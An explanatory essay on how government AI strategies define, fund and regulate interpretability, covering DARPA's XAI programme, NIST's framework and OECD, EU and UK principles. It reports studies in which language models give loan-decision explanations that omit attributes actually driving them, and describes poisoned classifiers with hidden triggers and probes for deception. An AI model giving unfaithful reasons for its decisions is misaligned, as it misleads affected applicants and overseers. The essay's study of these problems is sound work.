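# How government AI strategies classify and fund interpretability

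## What governments mean by interpretability, explainability and transparency

Interpretability is the study of how to make an AI system's behaviour, decisions and inner workings understandable to people. Computer scientists in universities and companies do most of the work, but governments fund some of it and require some of it by law. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) dates the first research programme on "explainable AI" to a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Other governments and agencies have since included the idea in standards, national strategies and statutes. Their aims differ. An army wants operators who can tell when to rely on a machine, while a credit regulator wants reasons that a rejected borrower can use. Their documents also use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" loosely.

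### A refused loan

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes how an AI system that judges a bank's loan applications is developed. A learning algorithm searches the records of earlier applicants (income, age, home address) for patterns that go with repaying on time. The finished system then estimates the bank's risk from a new applicant's data, so it can turn someone down without anyone having written a rule for refusing people.

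Whether a person can read a model's decision rule depends on the type of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a loan officer can see, for example, that debt lowered an applicant's score more than income raised it. A neural network passes the same inputs through layers of arithmetic, each mixing the results of the one before, and after a few layers no single number represents debt or income. This is also a legal problem for American lenders. Modarres (2018) points out in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* that two federal credit laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and that a neural network offers no clear mechanism for finding them.

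Even with access to every number in a neural network, a bank may be unable to explain what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also describes the inner workings of the most capable models as "poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2025).

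One response is to avoid opaque networks altogether. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) proposes a two-layer risk model in which each first-layer node is a small, meaningful score, so the whole calculation stays readable. According to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), some researchers hold that readable models are less accurate, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies that they often are not, and that high-stakes decisions should avoid a black box unless someone has shown that no readable model does as well. Rudin's position looks strong for tabular loan data, but it offers less help with models that have to read letters or hold a conversation.

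### Three answers to "why?"

If the bank keeps its neural network, an applicant who asks for an explanation can get a ranking of inputs, a finding about the network's internals, or a document about the system.

A separate program can produce the ranking after the decision by making many slight changes to the application and recording how the network's output moves. It then reports that the ratio of debt to income mattered most and length of employment second. This is a post-hoc explanation. Phillips and colleagues note that such tools often need only to send the network inputs and read its outputs. Tools that work this way are called black-box methods, while white-box methods use the network's internals. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as how much more income the applicant would have needed for the bank to approve. Explainability,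 the older term in defence, standards and law, means giving a user such reasons for a system's outputs.

A system's stated reasons may be wrong even when its decision is right. Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what caused the output; Phillips and colleagues call it "explanation accuracy" and treat it as separate from the accuracy of the decision. Explanation and cause can differ widely in language models, which will write fluent reasons for anything they decide. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers, using 2,500 synthetic applications. They created paired versions of an application that differed in one attribute and examined the pairs where the decision flipped. If the flips ran in one direction more often than chance allows, the attribute was influencing decisions. If the model's written reasoning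 cited the attribute in no more than 30% of those pairs, they counted the influence as unmentioned.

Religion met both conditions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the explanation for the refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the explanation for the approval said good credit outweighed the same ratio. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues call it a systematic shift rather than proof of discrimination. But an applicant who believed the explanation for the refusal would pay down debt, even though debt was not what separated the two decisions.

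An auditor might therefore want to examine the model's internal activity, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that activity to detect some property. To test for gender, the auditor runs texts through the model, records the numbers at one layer, and trains the probe to identify from those numbers alone which texts carry gender information. If the probe does well on texts that were not used to train it, the numbers at that layer contain gender information.

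A probe's score depends on the test sentences as well as the model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who uses the same probe on the same model twice. It scores 0.70 on a realistic collection of sentences, most of which mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a smaller sample of a hundred. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A low score can therefore mean that the model is unbiased or that the test is weak. Probes also detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, so a model with a high score may carry information about gender without using it to decide anything.

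To find out what the model can use, researchers change the internals and watch the output. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this for mortgages; both work at the Bank of England but write in their own names. They built 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or White Americans. Google's open model Gemma 3 approved 27.13% of the first group and 27.27% of the second, which is no gap at all in statistical terms. They then averaged the difference in internal activity between the members of each pair and added it back while the model processed an application:

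new activity = old activity + α × (average Black–White difference)

Making the addition in the middle layers at the strongest setting (α = 40) turned almost all of 32 approved White-name applications into refusals. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, so swapping names does not by itself explain the result. Steering refused applications towards approval hardly worked in either racial direction. In Qwen2.5, another open model, steering worked best on approved applications with Black-associated names, so an auditor cannot assume that the finding from one model applies to another.

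A push of forty times the natural difference does not occur in ordinary use, and the unmodified model treated the two groups alike. The experiment shows that the model contains race-linked information in a form that can drive the decision, but not that this information drove any real decision. Tripathy and Buckmann also could not locate the information within the model. They tried sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many separate features for people to label, and found no feature for race.

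This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside its network. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish it from input ranking because it aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, not just why it made a particular decision. The most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability is reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals. Probing is less ambitious because researchers have to choose in advance what to look for.

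The bank can also provide a document that covers, for example, the system's purpose, its training data, its error rate and who handles complaints. A model card is a common format for this. In law and policy, transparency usually means a duty to provide such information, and the bank can often meet it without examining the network's internals. A regulator may find the document more useful than any probe, but the refused applicant learns nothing from it about their own case.

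Official definitions are less clear-cut. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US standards agency is now revising, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" and interpretability covers "why". By those definitions, the study of a network's mechanisms is explainability, although its researchers call it interpretability. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability partly in terms of the person, as the degree to which someone gains information about the system and can use it. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to a current American research programme, applies the word to behaviour and decisions as well as internals. Nannini and colleagues reviewed EU, US and UK policy documents and found coarse notions of explanation and no consensus on what counts as a valid one. Because usage varies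 this much, the word "interpretability" in a programme's title is weak evidence of what the programme does.

### How a government classifies the research

Official statistics classify research funding by its purpose. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the manual countries use to measure research spending, links budgets to policy through "socioeconomic objectives". Statistics Finland's *Socio-economic objective* adds that funding is classified from the funder's viewpoint, under headings that include energy, industrial production and defence. Interpretability has no heading of its own because it is a technique, so two teams training the same probe on the same model could be counted under different headings.

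The objective leaves out most of what a researcher or a citizen would want to know. Five questions recover it, and they apply to every programme, standard and law in this field:

1. What purpose does the government give?
2. Who has to understand the AI system?
3. Which body is in charge?
4. What instrument does it use: a grant, a contract, a standard or a law?
5. What counts as success?

Governments have given four main purposes for interpretability. For defence, it should let military and intelligence staff judge an AI system's output and anticipate its failures. For trustworthiness, it should give users and the public good reason to rely on a system, alongside qualities such as fairness, privacy and security. For safety, it should reveal dangerous properties of advanced models. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for access to internal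 mechanisms to spot deception, and points to probes as simple lie detectors. For compliance, it should let an organisation meet a legal duty to give reasons or information, as the American lender must.

The kind of explanation an AI system needs to provide depends heavily on who has to understand it. Tomsett and colleagues list six roles. In the loan case, these are the builders, the staff who operate the system, the managers who set the decision rules, the applicant, the past borrowers whose data trained it, and the regulators who examine it. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender worries that a clear answer would let people game the system. Tomsett and colleagues apply the same roles to a military strike, where analysts operate the system, a commander decides, and a tribunal may later examine the decision. The person affected is the target, who would like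 to know how to avoid detection. Giving the affected person a right to an explanation is natural in lending but makes no sense in a military strike.

The body in charge influences the approach. NIST is a measurement institute, and Phillips and colleagues, writing for it, present their principles as a step towards measuring explanations. AI Forge combines DARPA with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, and with CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, so it has to reconcile three approaches.

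The OECD distinguishes between contracts and grants. Under a contract, the government buys research services and may secure rights over the results. Under a grant, it transfers money without asking for significant rights, though it may set milestones. Standards and laws instead apply to people who build and use AI systems. Standards give technical specifications that are often voluntary, while laws are binding.

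Success is the hardest of the five to define. A lender's explanation might count as successful if applicants understand it, or if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Phillips and colleagues accept that these standards can conflict, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to a layperson, while a short one may be clear but incomplete. DARPA asks for "mission-relevant benchmarks", which a credit regulator would have no reason to adopt.

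One document can serve several purposes. Phillips and colleagues write about trust but also mention debugging and compliance with American credit law and European data protection law. *America's AI Action Plan* groups interpretability with control and robustness in one policy item and lists advancing the science of AI in another. Yet AI Forge, which grew out of the plan, includes a challenge on evaluating AI for scientific discovery.

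A government strategy can also call for interpretability without the funding or binding rules to support it. Korpan, in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, objects that the plan tells the NSF to invest in interpretable AI while the same administration is gutting the agency. That is a critic's description, but the right thing to check is whether money followed the instruction. In 2020, Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published guidance that Nannini and colleagues call the first comprehensive government technical report on explaining AI decisions. Three years later, Nannini and colleagues found no binding British standard or regulation on explainability to go with it.

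## DARPA's explainable AI programme for military users

DARPA funded its explainable AI programme (XAI) from the start. The agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of a software toolkit that came out of it. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), already contained most of the military argument for the programme and nearly all of its design.

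### Analysts and operators

DARPA wrote the call for proposals with two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large amounts of video, text and other data and recommends items for a closer look. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software becomes less reliable as conditions diverge from its training data. A recommendation without an explanation gives the analyst little help in deciding which items deserve more work and which can go into a report as evidence.

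The other is a test pilot or operator who decides how and when to use an autonomous vehicle. Conditions in the field often differ from the design specification, and units will want to use the vehicle on missions its designers never considered, so a good test record is less conclusive than it seems. David Gunning, who managed the programme in its early years, said in an AFCEA interview, *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, that if an unmanned vehicle comes back from a mission having failed or turned round, its operator will want a debrief.

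Gunning also described a system that researchers had trained to tell huskies from wolves. When they checked which parts of each picture it used, they found that it relied on snow, because all the wolf photographs had snow and the husky photographs did not. This usually worked, so an accuracy score would have looked fine, but a user who has seen the snow highlighted can predict that the system will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

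DARPA uses the phrase "appropriate trust" to mean relying on the machine where it performs well and overriding it where it does not. Gunning (2016) showed prospective bidders a set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that lists the questions a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), which requested the funding, makes a slightly different case, arguing that developers, users and senior leaders must "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems. Confidence can differ from appropriate trust, since an accurate explanation of the wolf detector ought to make a commander less willing to deploy it. At least on paper, the research teams worked towards appropriate trust, the stricter aim.

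The same budget document lists $11.1 million for XAI in fiscal year 2017. A year later DARPA listed $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.05 million for 2020. Funding for the first three years totals about $47 million. Gunning had told bidders to expect eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, which is roughly in line with these amounts. DARPA offered contracts and similar agreements but not grants, so it could require monthly reports, source code and a software toolkit at the end.

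### Models, interfaces and psychology

DARPA divided the research into explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. The model had to produce reasons along with its answers, and the interface had to convey those reasons through pictures, text or dialogue to someone doing a job. DARPA wanted each team to build the model and interface together because it expected machine learning researchers and interface designers to make more progress by collaborating.

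In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha justify the military programme's funding of psychology by pointing to the history of AI. Early AI programs reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but these traces did not give users the understanding they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not necessarily an explanation. Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to reflect this interest in how people understand explanations.

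Eleven teams from universities and companies built models with interfaces. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. The programme also produced *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), which covers psychological theories, the history of explanation in AI and ways to test systems on people, and has a bibliography of about sixty pages.

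In IHMC's model of the process, a user receives an explanation and revises their mental model, which is their understanding of what the system does and why. A better mental model should improve the user's performance on the task and help them judge when to rely on the system. Any of these steps can fail. A user can like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the system well but perform no better because the task was already easy.

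DARPA set two kinds of challenge problem, one for each military user. For data analytics, a system had to classify events in multimedia data, and a person had to decide which of its findings to accept. For autonomy, a system learned by trial and reward to act in a simulation, and a person had to decide which future tasks to give it. Three teams worked on both, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

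DARPA planned an 18-month first phase in which each team chose its own test problems, followed by 30 months of evaluations on common ones. The early test material bore little resemblance to combat. Gunning and Aha list Atari games, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about photographs, and videos of people cooking. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) used a simulated drone, which was closer to military use. Games and public datasets are cheap, safe and easy for other researchers to reuse, but a good result in StarCraft II is only weak evidence of how a system would perform in an analyst's work.

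### The accuracy trade-off

DARPA's technical plan assumed a trade-off between a model's predictive accuracy and its explainability, which the call describes as an "inherent tension". Deep neural networks are often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easy to follow but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that places each technique by its performance and explainability.

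DARPA calls its graph of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability "notional" because it reflects expert opinion, not measurements. Cynthia Rudin objects that readable models often perform as well as less readable ones. Her objection applies directly to the graph, but it is weaker for images and video, which are hard to analyse with a short list of rules. DARPA also funded several strategies at once so that later developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for how much explanation.

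One strategy, which DARPA called deep explanation, keeps the neural network and tries to make its internal features understandable. Raytheon BBN's question-answering system EQUAS matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons influenced an answer, EQUAS could report, for example, that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. It could also highlight the relevant part of an image, retrieve similar cases from its training data, and give reasons for rejecting other answers. Another version of deep explanation trains a second network to write explanations for the first. DARPA noted that this could work without identifying the first network's features, so the explanations may not reflect how the first network reached its answer.

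Other teams built models that are interpretable by design. The University of Texas at Dallas used a family of probabilistic logic models, which includes decision trees, to recognise activities in video and text. Users could inspect the models, correct them and add background knowledge.

The remaining strategy, model induction, uses black-box methods to infer a simpler version of the original model. It can be used on almost any model, but the simpler version only approximates the original's behaviour.

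CAMEL, built by a team under the company Charles River Analytics, shows how these ideas combine in practice. DARPA classed it as model induction, but Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described its subject as a "grey box", and the method does read the network's internals. One of the team's test cases was a network that detects pedestrians in images. CAMEL explains such a network in four steps:

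1. People define concepts that make sense in the domain, such as whether a figure has visible legs.
2. CAMEL searches the network's internal activity for the way it represents each concept.
3. It runs experiments that add or remove a concept and records how the network's output changes.
4. It builds a causal model from the results and uses it to write a narrative for the user, covering what the network did, which features of the data influenced it, and how changing them would change the answer.

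CAMEL has an advantage over a plain ranking of inputs because the experiments in its third step test whether a concept affects the output. Its weakness is that it depends on the list of concepts. If nobody had thought to include snow, CAMEL could have given a causal account of the wolf detector that seemed complete but left out the feature the detector relied on.

The programme's own results also complicate the trade-off. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Turek, who was managing the programme by its end, presents a Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom. It uses an explanation algorithm to find the evidence behind a classifier's first guess, compares it with the evidence the classifier learned from in training, and can change the guess if the two do not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.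 These results show that work on explanation can raise accuracy, but they do not disprove the claim that opaque models predict best, because the classifier is still a deep network.

### How the programme tested explanations

Gunning and Aha concede that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but they insist on experiments with people. For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory and IHMC wrote an evaluation template, and the development teams used it to run their own studies. That is less independent than it sounds when one hears that the programme had a government evaluator. The template called for four conditions:

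- the explainable system with its explanations switched off
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with partial explanations, to find out which parts help
- a leading conventional system that cannot explain itself

Switching the explanations on and off while keeping the same underlying model isolates their effect on the user. The conventional system provides a baseline for accuracy, so a team could not use a good interface to hide a weak model.

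Teams then asked users to rate how satisfying and useful they found an explanation. To test a user's mental model of the system, researchers could show the user a new case and ask what the system would do. Teams also measured task performance, meaning how well users did the job, and appropriate trust, meaning whether they knew when to follow a recommendation and when to reject it. DARPA's framework also listed the ability to correct the system's errors, but as "extra credit", because the agency thought this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

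These measures do not always agree. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) cites a study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. It therefore recommends testing mental models in more than one way. As a shortcut, it suggests testing the mental models of 10 to 12 people and, if the results agree with performance, measuring only performance in later studies.

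### What the user studies found

Turek put the number of participants at 12,700. About 1,900 took part under the guidance of a research team, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, about 85% of the total, worked through the experiments unmonitored, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Online participants can show whether an explanation is readable, but they are a poor substitute for experienced analysts working to a deadline.

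Turek's first conclusion was that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them. This is the least useful finding for a military buyer, since people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. Turek also concluded that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in edge cases. But interpreting them takes mental effort, which could hurt performance. Turek warned that the measures can change over time, so results from a single session may be misleading.

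The finding about wrong answers is the best support for DARPA's original case, because an operator most needs an explanation when the machine is about to make a mistake. But Turek gave no effect sizes for it, and individual studies varied widely.

In Charles River's main study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a specially built StarCraft II game, first alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the same kind of helpers after CAMEL had explained them. The team had to make the game hard enough for help to be useful and give the AI both strengths and weaknesses, since players would have little to learn about a helper that was always right. The team also had to overcome "impressively wrong mental models". Explanations improved both the players' mental models and their joint performance with the AI. There was no significant improvement without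 explanations, which counts against the possibility that players simply got better with practice.

In an earlier, less encouraging test of CAMEL, 22 people used it on the pedestrian task. The explanations increased their trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but did not make them better at predicting what it would do. This is an awkward result for a programme about appropriate trust, because better understanding was meant to justify the increase in trust.

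PARC's drone system, COGLE, had a similar problem. Its interface marked risks on a map to help users interpret a flight plan. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports a study that tested whether people could learn from such explanations to pick the better drone for a mission by themselves. Explanations given after the decision had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues thought people would benefit more from seeing the explanation before a decision that they and the AI make together. That seems sensible, but it differs from the debrief that Gunning had described.

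Rutgers University instead explained a decision by showing well-chosen examples from the training data. With GE Healthcare, the team tried this on chest images that might show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which Turek noted is a common battlefield injury. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is good evidence about their mental models of the algorithm, but an accurate mental model is not enough, since a doctor who can predict the algorithm perfectly still has to find out whether the patient's lung has collapsed.

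In Berkeley's driving research, users could give a self-driving system advice in the form of written rules. This improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did, so people may care more about being able to change what a machine does than about hearing its reasons.

By 2021 the programme had also widened its audience. In its 2016 call, DARPA named the end user as the target of XAI, and the Charles River team stressed that it was explaining AI to users, not developers. Turek's briefing adds developers, commanders, policymakers and regulators. Some of the clearest successes were tools for developers and testers. Guided Zoom, for example, corrects a classifier without needing an operator to read anything, which is a real gain but not quite the one DARPA had set out to achieve.

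### Satisfying explanations and true ones

Critics of explainable AI object that an explanation can satisfy a user without being faithful, and DARPA's call gave them grounds for this objection. It allowed teams to infer approximate models "solely for the purpose of explanation", and suggested that story generation might help to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. Gunning acknowledged in the AFCEA interview that an induced model may not match the algorithm inside the black box.

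The programme held that an explanation should be judged by what it does for the person using it. Gunning and Aha treat satisfaction as one measure among several, and include tests of prediction, performance and trust to catch explanations that please people without helping them. An operator doesn't need an exact account of a network with millions of parts if a simplified one lets them predict failures correctly.

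This is a decent answer, but it depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose a second network, trained on human descriptions, explains the wolf detector's answers by pointing to grey fur and a long muzzle, when the detector is actually responding to snow. Users would find this explanation satisfying and would do well on a prediction test made of ordinary photographs, because in those photographs the grey animals with long muzzles are the ones standing in snow. Only a husky in snow or a wolf on grass would show that the explanation is false. IHMC seems to have understood this danger, since its method has users explore boundary cases, including ways to fool a neural network, but a given study may not have included enough of these cases.

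None of the programme's standard measures tested faithfulness directly. Gunning and Aha list "accuracy", but as part of the user's subjective rating of an explanation. Users are badly placed to rate accuracy because they can't see what the system is doing, which is why they need the explanation. CAMEL's experiments on the network offered a better check, as did Berkeley's stated aim of first generating accurate explanations of a model's behaviour and then selecting the useful ones.

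Even a faithful explanation can fail to be useful. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites research on a clinical decision tool in which more detailed explanations could increase trust but also lead people to rely on the system too much. It also cites a study in which the order in which users saw the system's correct and incorrect predictions affected their mental models and performance more than the explanations did. If that holds for soldiers, an operator's early experience with a system may matter more than how its explanations are designed.

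Robert Hoffman, who led IHMC's work on XAI, later criticised how researchers evaluate AI systems. Hoffman (2022) objected to studies with too many conditions, measures and hypotheses, and to frequent appeals to "marginal significance", meaning results that just miss the usual statistical threshold. Hoffman recommended studying the thinking that the future job will require before the project begins. The criticism was general, but a template with four conditions and a long list of measures could easily produce the same faults.

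### Defence and intelligence programmes that followed

Several other programmes took up parts of the work, some while XAI was still running. They mostly shifted from helping a person understand a decision to establishing some property of the machine.

DARPA's 2018 budget document calls the Assured Autonomy programme "an outgrowth" of XAI. The programme aimed to provide continual assurance that autonomous systems that learn are safe, because existing testing and verification methods worked only for systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings. Its tools included formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system keeps within stated limits. An operator could rely on such a proof without knowing why the system made a particular decision. DARPA planned to spend $14.7 million on the programme in 2018 and $18.0 million in 2019, not far below its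 planned spending on XAI in those years.

Competency-Aware Machine Learning stayed closer to the original concern with trust. DARPA said in its announcement, reproduced in I-Connect007's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*, that autonomous systems cannot tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting makes the systems less competent. The programme aimed to build machines that assess and report their own competence, so that users would know when to trust a machine, without explaining why it acted as it did.

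TrojAI, from the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, dealt with sabotaged classifiers. An attacker can poison a classifier's training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in an image, and then gives a wrong answer. Turek described joint work in which Carnegie Mellon University applied XAI methods to this problem. Its tool is for a person inspecting a classifier for sabotage, and its explanations succeed if they help find it. The person uses the tool to generate altered images that suggest what the trigger might be, then tests them on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The team also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

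In 2022 DARPA invited proposals for ANSR, a programme to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, the explicit logic of early AI. Its stated purpose was to make systems robust, assured and therefore trustworthy for missions such as surveillance and logistics. Gunning and Aha had described the old logical systems as too brittle for the real world. ANSR aimed to recover their readable reasoning while keeping the gains of machine learning.

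## Explainability as a mark of trustworthy AI

Outside defence, governments have mostly treated explainability as one of several properties that make it reasonable for the public to rely on an AI system. The others include accuracy, privacy, security and fairness. If a bank's lending model gives clear reasons for each refusal but leaks applicants' tax records, the applicants still have good grounds to distrust it. On this view, a developer may need to give up some explainability to get more of another property.

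### One property among seven

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the American standards agency released in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists explainability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI but gives it no special status. By contrast, it treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and relates accountability and transparency to all the other characteristics.

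The best argument for including explainability is that it helps people check the other properties. NIST concedes that a transparent system may be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. It also considers explainable systems easier to debug, monitor and audit. Another argument is that explainability could make the public more willing to accept AI. In a 2021 NIST report, Phillips and colleagues warned that suspicions of bias may slow society's adoption of AI. In its later framework, NIST assumes that "perceptions of negative risk" come from an inability to make sense of a system's output. That can't be the only cause, since a refused applicant might fully understand a lending model and still object to its use of home addresses.

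Explainability can also conflict with the other properties. A bank that explains a refusal by showing similar borrowers who defaulted may reveal private details about them. Phillips and colleagues also worry about trade secrets, because someone who collects many explanations might piece together how the model works, even if each one reveals little. They cite an argument that counterfactual explanations reduce this risk because they need not reveal a system's inner workings. NIST expects organisations to analyse such conflicts, but warns that the analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". Each organisation has to decide that for itself, according to the values at stake.

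### The OECD, EU and UK principles

In 2019 the OECD adopted AI principles, including one on transparency and explainability. Under this principle, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge its output. The principles are not legally binding, but they gave countries with very different laws a shared text. In its 2020 note *Can AI Explain Itself?*, the American law firm Wiley called explainability a core component of the "U.S.-backed" principles. NIST later adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system for its own framework and adopted the OECD's term "AI actors" for the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate one.

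In the same year, an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group preferred the word "explicability" and considered explicability crucial to users' trust. As Nannini and colleagues describe the guidelines, people should be able to understand and challenge a system's capabilities, purpose and decisions. For the bank, technical explainability would mean that staff can understand and trace a refusal. Explicability would also cover what the bank wanted the system for and how that shaped its design.

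The expert group allowed for systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Their developers could assess the effects on people's rights indirectly, for example with a simpler stand-in model. The need for an explanation would also depend on how much harm a decision could do, so a refused mortgage would need more explanation than a bad film recommendation.

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made "appropriate transparency and explainability" one of five principles. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, and did not at first write them into law. A financial regulator and a medical one could therefore expect quite different explanations. The word "appropriate" makes the principle easy to accept, but the government left regulators to decide what it means.

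### NIST's four principles

NIST researchers tried to pin down what makes an explanation good. NIST published two reports on the subject in 2021. The April report, by David Broniatowski, is about the psychology of explanation, and argues that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements. (Nannini and colleagues discuss both reports but swap their report numbers.) The September report, by Phillips and colleagues, proposes four principles for any AI system that has to be explainable:

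1. Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the way the system works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

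Phillips and colleagues deliberately attach no measure of quality to the principle called "explanation", so a bank could arguably satisfy it by telling every refused applicant that a model had assessed their financial history. The next two principles require explanations to be meaningful and accurate. "Your debt payments take up too much of your income" is meaningful to most people, but it is accurate only if debt lowered the score. The language model that called an applicant's debt-to-income ratio insurmountable, then excused the same ratio in an otherwise identical application, gave a clear but probably inaccurate explanation.

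A less obvious part of explainability is a system's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier. If a user uploads a picture of an apple, the system should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify, the system should report that instead of guessing the species. Similarly, a lending model trained on people with regular salaries might pass a fisherman's application to a loan officer because it has seen too few seasonal incomes to judge one. DARPA also wanted its users to know when a system would fail.

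Phillips and colleagues reported in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure whether an explanation is accurate and whether it is meaningful to different audiences. They also accepted that some AI systems may not need to provide explanations.

### What a bank would do under the framework

NIST separates three terms that other agencies often use interchangeably. Transparency is how much information people can get about a system and its outputs. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability is "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes".

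Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 540 and the bank refuses the loan. Transparency would involve disclosing that an AI system scored the application, what data it used and who can review the result. Explainability would involve showing how the model turned income, debt and the other inputs into 540. Interpretability would involve explaining what 540 means, perhaps that the model predicts one in five such borrowers will default and the bank accepts no more than one in ten. The bank could provide any one of these without the other two. For example, it could explain what the score means even if nobody there can follow the calculation.

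The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and explainability comes mainly under "measure". NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions. A bank that followed its advice on explanation would do roughly the following:

1. Use a model that is explainable by design where possible, such as a decision tree or a linear model.
2. Record the model's type, training data, proposed uses and decision thresholds, and its error rates for different demographic groups.
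3. Explain the model by several methods, and test whether the explanations are faithful to it, consistent with each other and hard to manipulate.
4. Try the explanations out before launch on loan officers and on people who might apply for loans.
5. After launch, keep logs, track how often staff override the model and how quickly the bank answers complaints, and check whether the model's behaviour has changed.

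A bank that bought its model from another company would also have to work out how to get an explanation of the model. These requirements are much more demanding than publishing a model card, and on faithfulness they go further than DARPA's standard measures did.

NIST's Playbook offers suggestions, and it leaves organisations to decide "what level of explainability or interpretability is required". A bank could therefore choose a low level, meet it and truthfully report that it had followed the framework. In 2023, NIST also did not know whether following the framework makes systems more trustworthy, because it had left evaluations of effectiveness for later.

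### The framework since the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The list did not include explainability. Fairness seems more likely to be affected, because NIST's description of it mentions "equality and equity".

NIST had not finished the revision by August 2026, when the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a new version was in progress. The 2023 text, which includes explainability and interpretability among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, remained current. NIST also kept using the term "trustworthy" in new work. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a supplement on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", according to its *AI Risk Management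 Framework* page.

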